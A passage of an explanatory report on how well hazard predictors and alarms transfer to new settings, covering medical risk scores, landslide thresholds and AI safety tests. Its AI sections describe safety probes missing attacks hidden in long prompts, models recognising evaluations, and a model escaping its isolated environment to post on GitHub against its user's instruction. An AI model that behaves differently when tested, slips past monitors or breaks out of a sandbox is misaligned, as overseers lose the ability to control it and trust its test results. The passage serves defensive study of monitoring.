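| A malicious customer | Sometimes, from identity checks and use | Yes for future access, but not for help already given |
| A jailbreak | Only if someone reports it or monitoring detects it | Often, by changing the safeguards |
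| Stolen weights | Only if it detects the theft | No |
| Released weights | It sees the release, but not most later use | No |

When access is reversible, a developer can wait for evidence of the condition if it can detect the condition and cut off access before much harm occurs. If the alarm was false, the developer restores access and users have lost a few hours or days of use.

With stolen or released weights, an alarm that sounds after the condition appears may prevent very little harm, though society can still respond, for instance by repairing the software flaws that the model finds. If the later alarm in the worked example prevents only 20% of the harm, the rule that needs both indicators is never the best choice. Doing nothing is better when L is less than about 15 times C, and acting on the capability alone is better when L is more than that.

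A developer that can withdraw a model needs to consider mainly the chance that the condition will appear before its next review. Released weights stay available, so their developer has to consider a longer period. If there is a 10% chance each year that someone able and willing to misuse the model will start using it, the chance that at least one such person will do so within ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

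This greatly changes how to read a capability test. In the worked example, a model that tests positive has a 66% chance of having the capability. The chance of harm is then about 7% if the enabling condition has a 10% chance of occurring, and about 43% if it has a 65% chance. Even after a negative test, there is a 5% chance that the model has the capability, so the chance of harm over ten years is about 3.3%. Withholding the weights would then be worthwhile if the loss were more than about 30 times the cost of withholding them.

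That downside may be large, because researchers and network defenders also use open models. But before the release, the developer has to compare it with the loss, accounting for the exposure factor that Anterola and colleagues use.

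## Why a predictor that works where it was tested can fail elsewhere

The calculations so far use a fixed hit rate and false alarm rate for each test, but these rates often change when the test is used in a new setting. Medicine has some of the best evidence of this, because many hospitals use the same risk scores and record what happens to their patients.

### Ranking cases and getting the probability right

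*Discrimination* is how well a predictor ranks dangerous cases above safe ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. A perfect predictor has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. Calibration is separate, since a predictor can rank every case correctly and still get all the probabilities wrong.

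A predictor that doubles every probability keeps the same AUC, because AUC depends only on how the predictor ranks cases. But a trigger rule set at 10% will then fire when the true chance of harm is only 5%.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) discusses EuroSCORE, which estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers checked it against 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline.

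Suppose a hospital took extra precautions whenever EuroSCORE gave a risk above 10%. If the score overestimated every patient's risk by the same factor at any given time, that threshold corresponded to a true risk of about 7.3% at the start and about half that, 3.7%, at the end. Someone who checked only the AUC would not have noticed the change. Van Calster and colleagues say that when a predictor moves to a new place or time, its calibration is usually more fragile than its discrimination, which is what the AUC measures.

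### When the hazard is rarer in the new setting

The simplest cause of poor calibration is a change in the base rate. The test in the opening example had a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Its alarms were right 67% of the time at a base rate of 10%, but only 15% of the time at 1%. The test is equally good in both settings, because its hit rate and false alarm rate don't depend on how common the hazard is. But a developer with an action threshold of 20% should act on the alarm at the 10% base rate and ignore it at 1%.

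A predictor that outputs a probability needs correcting when the base rate changes. A fall in the base rate from 10% to 1% divides the odds by 11. If the predictor was well calibrated in the old setting and still gives 10% for a case in the new one, the true chance is about 1%. A developer that wants to act when the true chance reaches 10% has to raise the threshold on the predictor's output to 55%.

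Base rates can differ a lot even between hospitals that treat the same condition. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres.

### Different cases, different measurements and a changed link

Hit rates and false alarm rates can change too. One reason is that the new setting has *different cases*. Suppose a test catches 95% of obvious hazards and 50% of subtle ones. If 80% of the hazards are obvious, its hit rate is 86%. If only 20% are obvious, the same test has a hit rate of 59%.

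Cases that resemble each other are also harder to rank. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for heart disease, whose median AUC fell from 0.76 in the data used to build them to 0.64 in new data. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, the figure was 0.68. About a third of the fall therefore occurred because the new patients were more alike, having come from clinical trials, which tend to admit a narrower range of people.

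*Different measurement* can worsen a predictor's performance just as much. Researchers trained a model to predict hip fractures from X-rays, and its AUC was 0.78. When they compared patients of similar age, weight and symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched details such as scanner type and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The model seems to have relied heavily on signs of how the hospital had handled the patient, so it might be of very little use at a hospital with different scanners or routines.

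People can also differ in how they record the same indicator. In a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, clinicians recorded anywhere from roughly 0 to 20% of their patients as using hormonal therapy. Some had asked more thoroughly than others, and they disagreed about what counted. More careful measurement doesn't necessarily help, because a predictor fitted to rough readings may do worse on precise ones.

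The third cause is a *changed link* between indicator and harm, meaning that the same readings now go with a different chance of harm. This probably happened to EuroSCORE, because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved, and patients with the same risk factors became less likely to die.

Acting on a predictor's warnings can change the link between predicted risk and actual harm. If doctors treat the patients it marks as high-risk, fewer of them come to harm, and the predictor appears to overestimate their risk.

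### What recalibration can repair

*Recalibration* means adjusting a predictor's probabilities to fit outcomes in the new setting, without changing how it combines its indicators. A common method uses log-odds:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

The number a moves every estimate up or down, and b corrects estimates that are too extreme or not extreme enough. If a is 0 and b is 0.5, a prediction of 90% becomes 75% and a prediction of 10% becomes 25%. Recalibration keeps the cases in the same order as long as b is positive, so it cannot improve the AUC.

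| What has changed | Can recalibration repair it? |
|---|---|
| The base rate, with the same hit and false alarm rates | Yes |
| The cases are harder to tell apart | It can correct the probabilities but not the ranking |
| Every reading of a single indicator is too high by the same amount | Yes |
| Readings are noisier or depend on who takes them | It can correct the probabilities on average but not the ranking |
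| Harm is less likely at every score, by the same factor in the odds | Yes |
| One of several indicators no longer goes with harm | No, someone has to refit the predictor or find a new indicator |

Recalibration needs outcomes from the new setting, and an average correction from other places may be badly wrong there. Researchers tested a model of Covid-19 deaths on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On average, 65 people died for every 100 deaths the model predicted, but they calculated that a new group could plausibly have between 23 and 189 deaths per 100 predicted. A hospital that cut every estimate by a third to match this average might have made its predictions worse.

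Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that validating a predictor in a new setting takes at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. If that outcome occurs in 1% of cases, this means collecting at least 10,000 to 20,000 cases in total. At the rate Anthropic found in its tests, it would take more than two million runs to get 100 harmful ones.

Recalibration can also do harm if people have been acting on the predictor. Suppose a predictor correctly gives some patients a 20% risk, and treatment cuts that to 5%. An analyst who recalibrates to the observed outcomes will lower the prediction to 5%. If doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 10%, they will stop treating these patients, and the actual risk will go back to 20%. To avoid this, the analyst needs to know who received treatment and estimate what would have happened without it.

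### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of this kind involves a model that Epic Systems sells to warn staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic supplies software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted the sepsis model before Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

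Wong and colleagues used records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, from December 2018 to October 2019. The sample covered 27,697 adult patients and 38,455 hospital stays, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. Epic's model had calculated a score for each patient every 15 minutes. The researchers found an AUC of 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

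At an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases, or 67%, yet raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. It therefore caught 843 cases and raised 6,128 false alarms, so about 12% of its alerts were right. The same number of alerts placed at random would have caught about 460 cases. Doctors had also recognised most of the cases the model caught. Only 183 of those 843 patients had not received antibiotics in time, and they were the ones an alarm could have helped most.

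Much of the gap came from measurement. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says that Epic developed the model using cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official one and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was mistaken, but he thought its definition was of little use to patients. Hospitals that relied on Epic's figure had no easy way of knowing about this problem with the definition.

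Later tests of the same model gave very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. So the model could reach Epic's figure in some places, but a hospital could not assume it would get the same result.

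Epic released a second version in 2022. Version 1 used the same fixed weights everywhere, while hospitals can tune version 2 on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first. It beat version 1 in all four. The table shows the results with each health system's threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

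| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold score needed | False alarm rate | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

Even after local tuning, an alert threshold of 37 in one health system was equivalent to a threshold of 14 in another. If all four systems had used 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The model ranked patients by risk most accurately at MetroHealth, but its alerts there were right less often than in Oregon because MetroHealth had far less sepsis. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been right.

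The 2026 results may somewhat overstate how well the model predicts sepsis. Doctors could see the alerts, and an alert might lead them to order the tests and antibiotics that form part of the study's definition of sepsis. The rate of sepsis did not rise after the hospitals switched versions, which suggests this effect was small. The study did not test whether the model saved lives. Despite the better evidence, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, while 95 were using version 2.

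### Moving landslide thresholds between regions

Rainfall thresholds for landslides show how the link between an indicator and harm can vary by place. In one part of Emilia-Romagna, in northern Italy, Lagomarsino, Segoni and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative comparison between two different methodologies to define rainfall thresholds*, fitted the threshold

I = 22.46 × D^(−0.64),

where I is the average rainfall in millimetres per hour and D is the length of the storm in hours. An hour of rain crosses the threshold at about 22 millimetres, and a full day of rain at about 70 millimetres in total. Of the 71 landslides used to fit it, 68 were above the line.

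The method behind this equation came from neighbouring Tuscany, where officials already used it for warnings. Emilia-Romagna used another method, which detects rainfall that is unusual by local standards over periods of up to 245 days. Lagomarsino and colleagues refitted both methods to local data in each region and tested them on later landslides. Each method did better in one region and worse in the other, so refitting a method to local data doesn't guarantee that it's the best one for that region.

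Limited records were part of the difficulty. Emilia-Romagna's method needs 50 to 60 years of rainfall data, and only 3 of the 37 rain gauges in the Tuscan test area had records that long. The Tuscan method can work with 5 to 10 years of rainfall data but needs a full list of past landslides.

Using a threshold elsewhere without refitting it is riskier. In 2017, Indonesia began using a single rainfall threshold for the whole country. *Revised rainfall threshold in the Indonesian landslide early warning system* reports that this made predictions inaccurate and revises the threshold using 420 landslides in Java. The USGS fitted a model of post-wildfire debris flows to records from southern California and then used it throughout the western United States, according to *Regional models for postfire debris-flow likelihood and rainfall thresholds* (2026). A related Californian model, which predicts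 how much mud and rock will come down, overestimated the amount in other western regions by up to several orders of magnitude.

These models treat a given intensity of rain as equally dangerous everywhere. But slopes in wet places have already withstood many heavy storms, and it may take a much heavier one to move them. Researchers who studied the area burned by California's 2020 Dolan Fire got better predictions and fewer false alarms by dividing peak rainfall by what was normal for the area. This change can make a predictor easier to use in a new place, because rain at twice the usual heavy level may be about equally dangerous in two climates where rain at 30 millimetres an hour is not.

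### What must be the same in both settings

In *External Validity* (2015), computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim set out their formal method for deciding when a result from one setting carries over to another, mainly for the effects of treatments. They call this *transportability*. In one example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the researchers can average the Los Angeles effects, weighting each age by its share of New York's population.

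A similar calculation works for predicted harm. Suppose a developer finds that its agents break a rule in 1 of every 1,000 short tasks and 10 of every 1,000 long ones. In its tests, 80% of tasks are short, so the overall rate is 2.8 per 1,000. Among customers, only 30% of tasks are short. The developer can predict their rate without seeing any customer data on broken rules:

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.3 per 1,000.

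The result holds only if the rate for each type of task is the same for customers as in the tests and the developer knows the customers' mix of tasks. The developer also needs test data on every type of task that customers set, because reweighting cannot supply a rate for a type the developer never tested.

Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of what causes what and mark each place where the two settings may differ. If the settings may differ only in things researchers can measure in both, like age or length of task, reweighting the old data may be enough. If the process that turns those things into harm may also differ, the old data alone can't give the answer, and researchers have to collect more in the new setting. Some differences need no correction. For example, New Yorkers might speak more languages than people in Los Angeles, but researchers can ignore this if it has nothing to do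 with how the treatment works.

The method shows which assumptions a transfer depends on, but it can't show that they are true. A developer needs separate evidence that customers' long tasks are like the tested ones, and if it draws the wrong diagram, it will get a precise but wrong answer. Still, a critic can check the claim that the rate is the same for each length of task much more easily than the claim that the tests are representative.

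### Whether a predictor can ever count as validated

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is truly validated. A successful test in a new hospital covers only one place, one period and one group of patients. Even a model that did well in dozens of recent tests might fail in the next hospital. Every model also has an expiry date, usually unstated. They would stop calling models "externally valid" and put more effort into measuring how much performance varies. Hospitals should test a model locally before using it, monitor it afterwards and update it when it drifts.

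Other researchers look for predictors general enough to use where no local test is possible. Luna, Arango-Carmona and colleagues (2024), in *Urban landslides triggered under similar rainfall intensities in cities globally*, compiled records of 1,216 landslides in 26 cities and estimated a rainfall threshold for each city and one for all cities together. In 77% of the cities, the local threshold was indistinguishable from the global one, despite very different climates and terrain. The researchers suggest that cut slopes and faulty infrastructure make hillsides in cities fail in similar ways. They propose the global threshold as a baseline because few cities have landslide warnings and many lack the records to fit a threshold of their own.

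This is a good argument for having some alarm rather than none, and it gives a reason why the link should be the same in different cities. But "indistinguishable" is weaker than "the same". The cities average only 47 landslides each, so a local threshold would have to be quite unusual to be detected. The statistical method also pulls the estimates for cities with little data towards the overall average. About six cities did differ, and there is no way to tell whether a city without records would differ too.

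The two positions are largely compatible. Van Calster and colleagues recommend building models with data from many places, then leaving out each place in turn to see how well a model fitted to the rest predicts it. Luna and colleagues offer their threshold for cities with sparse records, not as a replacement for good local ones. Some evidence also supports combining local data with data from elsewhere. *Spatial Heterogeneity-Aware Multi-Hazard Susceptibility and Risk Mapping at Regional Scale* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a model trained elsewhere beat a locally trained one in one region and did much worse in another. A model trained on both kinds of data had the highest AUC in both regions.

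The real disagreement is about what to do before any local data exist. At that stage, a user can plan for the spread of past results instead of their average. Suppose a fifth health system had to choose a threshold for Epic's version 2 before collecting its own outcome data. A threshold of 14, the lowest of the four, would have caught at least 60% of sepsis in every system tested so far. It would also have caused many more false alarms in three of them, so it makes sense only if a missed case is much worse than an unnecessary check. The new system could raise the threshold as its own records accumulated.

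## How well tests of AI models predict hazards outside the test

Hospitals can check a sepsis alarm against the records of thousands of patients who did or did not develop sepsis. AI developers rarely have outcomes like these, but since 2025 researchers have compared results from several kinds of AI test with results from settings closer to real use. Some tests overestimated the hazard and others underestimated it.

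### Written tests and laboratory work

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on a written test about fixing failed experiments. If such a score predicts what a malicious beginner could do with the model's help, developers need strong safeguards. Two studies of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, examined how much models from that period helped beginners, one with written tasks and the other with laboratory work.

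In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult written and computer-based problems. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available.

The laboratory results were much less striking. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on tasks that model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.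 Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters, or it might have more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the low rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After seeing the results, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 recorded steps.

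The 4.16 figure is for correct answers, and the 1.42 figure is for finished laboratory tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written and laboratory studies for this reason. But the trial did test a prediction by experts and skilled forecasters, who had expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual share. Someone who set off an alarm in mid-2025 because of the written scores would probably have overestimated how much the models helped beginners in a laboratory.

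Part of the drop from test scores to real-world performance occurs when people use the models. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices using them. On the virology test, experts scored 22%, novices with AI 28%, and newer models alone 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

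The models also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The lower figure had made lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

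This matters for later models because Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. Sixty people in the AI group had requested materials. If good advice had led all of them to choose correctly, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. The figure might be lower, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

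Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Their trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. It is good evidence about beginners using mid-2025 models on these tasks, but weak evidence about experts, later models or a complete attack.

Repeating the trial for every release would be impractical. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was under way, according to METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run it. METR proposes running such trials about every six months and using written tests in between. This works only if the developer can still tighten safeguards after release, which isn't possible for models whose weights anyone can download.

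For now, developers rely on weaker evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial of whether its Beam model helped a novice plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection's laboratory trials were at an early stage.

### Simulated networks and real ones

The 32-step simulated attack also has gaps, and Anterola and colleagues do not treat it as a direct estimate of how often real attacks would succeed. Every model started from the same point of access, so the test didn't measure how well a model gets into a network. Because the simulated network had no active defenders, a noisy attack could score as well as a quiet one.

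Suppose a model succeeds against 30% of undefended networks but only 1% of defended ones, and one network in five is undefended. Its success rate against networks chosen at random is

0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 6.8%.

The simulation measures only the model's success rate against undefended networks, which is 30%. An attacker who can identify those networks and attacks no others succeeds at that rate. The actual hazard also depends on the model's success rate against defended networks, how common defended networks are and how attackers choose their targets.

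*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much AI helps human attackers, which the AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND, a research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, half of them with AI, attempted three complete simulated attacks. Most differences in completion were statistically insignificant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical skills.

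This trial also went out of date quickly. It tested models from 2025 as assistants to people, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview could complete the whole 32-step attack by itself. A trial of human attackers can miss the hazard from a model that can attack without them.

In 2026, Claude models broke into three organisations using basic methods, and at least two of the organisations did not notice. These cases show that an undefended simulation can be more realistic than it seems. But they are all successful break-ins, and the targets were not chosen at random, so they don't show how many better-defended organisations would have kept the models out.

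The other gap is between what a model can do when told to attack and what it does unprompted. OpenAI gives an example from its internal use of a long-running model in 2026. The model was working on a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Its user told it to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment, then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at such barriers.

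Tests designed for short tasks can miss this kind of persistence. If each attempt to escape has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18% over ten attempts and 87% over 100. A test that stops after ten attempts would poorly predict what happens when a model works for days.

### Monitors on unfamiliar data

A *probe* is a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether, for example, a user is asking for help with an attack. A probe needs little extra computation because the model produces this activity anyway. Many studies report almost perfect accuracy, but often on test examples from the same collections as the training examples.

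*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained and tested a probe on 18 collections of malicious and ordinary prompts. When the training and test prompts came from the same collections, the probe had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin left each collection out of training in turn and tested the probe on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. The chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a malicious one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, the AUC fell by between 0.08 and 0.165.

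The probes had partly learned to recognise the collections. If all the business emails in the training data are harmless, a probe can do well by treating anything that looks like a business email as safe, but it will then miss an attack hidden in one. Fomin tried several standard remedies, and none closed the gap. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reported an even larger effect, with probes that were more than 98% accurate on familiar data losing between 15 and 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data.

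Even a change in prompt length can disable a probe. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested Google DeepMind's probes for detecting cyberattack requests. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then hid attack requests in very long prompts that were mostly computer code.

| Type of probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
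|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over the whole prompt | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Gives more weight to some parts (attention) | 10% | 88% | 0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Attention within a short moving window | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Adds up the strongest signals, wherever they occur | 10% | 0% | 82% |

Averaging fails because a 100-word request is only about 0.01% of a 900,000-word prompt. The attention probe's failure would have been hard to notice in use, because it gave no false alarms on long ordinary prompts, and anyone who reviewed only its alarms would have seen nothing wrong.

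Training on long prompts fixed the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. The moving window did nearly as well without that cost. The last probe caught every long attack but would have been useless in practice because it also flagged most ordinary long prompts. Developers therefore need to measure both misses and false alarms in the new setting.

An easier partial remedy is to add a short instruction asking the model to classify the prompt, then read the probe at that point. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, found that this raised the AUC on unfamiliar collections by up to about 0.04. Asking the model to label prompts "A" or "B" improved the ranking about as much as asking for "malicious" or "benign". A developer would still have to recalibrate the probe's probabilities separately.

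Deception is also hard to probe for because models can deceive in many ways. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the best single probe raised the AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. They chose those probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is closer to an upper limit than to the gain developers should expect. They advise developers to decide which threat they are worried about and use a probe that matches it.

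More varied training data can also help. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on text in one neutral style failed after trivial changes, but training them on four more styles made them work on styles they had not seen. These probes still detected only that a model was working under instructions to deceive, not whether it had succeeded in deceiving anyone.

### When a model recognises the test

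*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use, much as drivers slow down near a speed camera, so the test can change the behaviour it is meant to measure.

Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests. It behaves unsafely in a share v of the tests it recognises and a share u of the others, and u is also its rate in real use. The tester measures

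r × v + (1 − r) × u.

If a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those, but behaves unsafely 5% of the time in other tests and in real use, the tester measures an unsafe rate of 1%, one fifth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 5%.

A test that finds no unsafe behaviour is weaker evidence if the model recognised that it was being tested. If 300 test runs produce no unsafe behaviour, the true rate is probably below 1%. But if the model recognised 240 of those runs as tests, only the other 60 provide evidence about real use, and the true rate could be as high as 4.9%. Making this correction requires knowing which runs the model recognised. Counting the runs in which its written reasoning mentions a test gives only a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

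A model can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic told the Claude models that they had no internet access, so a model could have treated a real company's network as part of the exercise. Its behaviour would then be weak evidence of what it would do if it knew the network was real.

Developers can make tests harder for models to recognise by building them from real use, in addition to tracking evaluation awareness, as OpenAI asks in its September guidelines. After its long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and found that improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. It also replayed past tasks with new safeguards in place. These replays were imperfect because the model may act differently the second time and OpenAI could not reconstruct every environment exactly.

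### Why 29 hazards are needed

The best evidence for an alarm would be its record on real hazards in the setting where people will use it. An alarm that misses 10% of hazards has a 0.9ⁿ chance of catching n in a row, which first falls below 5% when n is 29. An alarm with no misses must therefore catch at least 29 hazards before anyone can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 10%.

| Miss rate to rule out | Hazards needed with no misses | Hazards needed with one miss |
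|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

A good alarm can fail this test by chance. An alarm that misses 2% of hazards would catch all 29 only about 56% of the time.

Nobody wants to let 29 dangerous events happen to check an alarm. Harmful runs were also rare in Anthropic's tests, and at the same rate it would take about 680,000 runs to collect 29. Even 29 might not be enough, because the calculation assumes the hazards are independent. Anthropic's six harmful runs involved only three organisations, so they may provide less evidence than six unrelated cases would.

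The false alarm rate is much easier to measure than the miss rate because harmless cases are plentiful. If an alarm does not go off in any of 299 randomly chosen harmless cases, its false alarm rate is probably below 1%. A developer can therefore know quite precisely how often an alarm disrupts ordinary work while knowing very little about how many hazards it misses.

Developers can stage hazards to get the missing numbers without hurting anyone. Kramár and colleagues, for example, could write as many long attack prompts as they needed. But 29 successes on one kind of staged attack show only that the alarm works on that kind. Ten kinds of attack would need 29 successes each, or 290 in total, and the developer would still have to argue that real attacks resemble the staged ones.

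### Using an alarm that has been tested in only one setting

Developers will often have to use an alarm before they can validate it under the conditions that matter. They should start by stating exactly what they tested. A probe's trigger rule might cover single requests of up to 10,000 words for one version of a model, and a biology rule might cover beginners but not trained scientists. Someone must then spend time checking whether each new case falls within those limits. Publishing the limits could also help attackers find cases the alarm misses, so a developer may want to give the details only to auditors.

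In a new setting, the developer can run the alarm silently, recording when it would have sounded but taking no action. This shows the false alarm rate before the alarm disrupts anyone's work. But if the new setting has 100,000 cases a month and one in 10,000 is a hazard, ten hazards will get no response during a silent month. Keeping an older alarm active during that time reduces the danger.

A silent run also reveals few misses unless people review cases in which the alarm did not sound. If the alarm misses five of the ten hazards, reviewers who check 1,000 of those cases at random have about a 5% chance of finding any of the five. Replaying known failures, as OpenAI did, takes much less work. OpenAI judged that the misaligned actions its new safeguards missed were all of low severity. But a replay can't reveal kinds of failure that nobody has noticed.

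Near misses in the new setting can help recalibrate the predictor, but people record only the ones they notice, so recalibrating on these may leave the same blind spots. A developer also needs to set some aside for testing. With 40 near misses, it could keep 29 for testing, but that would leave 11 for recalibration, which is very few.

The developer can also lower the alarm's threshold as conditions move further from those it tested. Suppose an alarm has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and the scores of hazards and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width. In the new setting, hazards score one standard deviation lower, which cuts the hit rate to 61%. Lowering the threshold by the same amount restores the hit rate to 90% but raises the false alarm rate to 26%.

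Among 1,000 cases that include 10 hazards, the lower threshold catches about 3 more hazards and causes about 207 more false alarms. If acting fully prevents the harm, the lower threshold is worthwhile when the loss from one missed hazard is more than about 73 times the burden of acting on one alarm. The predictor must also still rank most hazards above harmless cases; otherwise, the developer needs a different predictor.

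When an alarm is used outside the conditions it was tested in, the safest default is to treat the lack of an alarm as no evidence either way and use a slower check or a stronger safeguard. Kramár and colleagues sent a probe's uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the estimates were imprecise. A developer could also send the language model any prompts of an untested length or type. The language model costs more than 10,000 times as much per prompt as the probe, so using both, with 8% of prompts sent to the language model, costs about 8% as much as sending it every prompt.

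Caution disrupts much more legitimate work when no quick second check exists. In biology, it may mean refusing legitimate scientific questions for months until a laboratory trial is complete. METR recommends building safeguards before trials show an urgent need for them, partly because early use lets developers reduce wrongful refusals. OpenAI likewise made the first safeguards for its long-running model deliberately conservative, then adjusted them to interrupt legitimate work less often.

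## Whether an alarm leaves time to act, and whether anyone acts

An alarm prevents harm only if someone acts on it in time. The lead time has to cover detecting the hazard, deciding what to do and doing it, and a delay at any of these steps can make an accurate alarm useless.

### Waiting for more evidence

A developer that counts incidents every week will sometimes have a bad week by chance, but several bad weeks in a row probably mean that something has changed. The *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) rule, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for factory inspection, adds up the excess over a reference level k:

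new total = max(0, old total + this week's count − k).

The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold. The total can't go below zero, so a long quiet period can't hide a later rise.

Suppose incidents normally average 2 a week, and the developer wants to know quickly if the average rises to 4. The developer sets k at 3. In this run, the true average rises at the start of week 7.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
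|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

A threshold of 2 gives a false alarm in week 3. A threshold of 3 avoids it and detects the rise in week 8, while a threshold of 6 detects it in week 10. If incidents occur independently, the long-run averages are:

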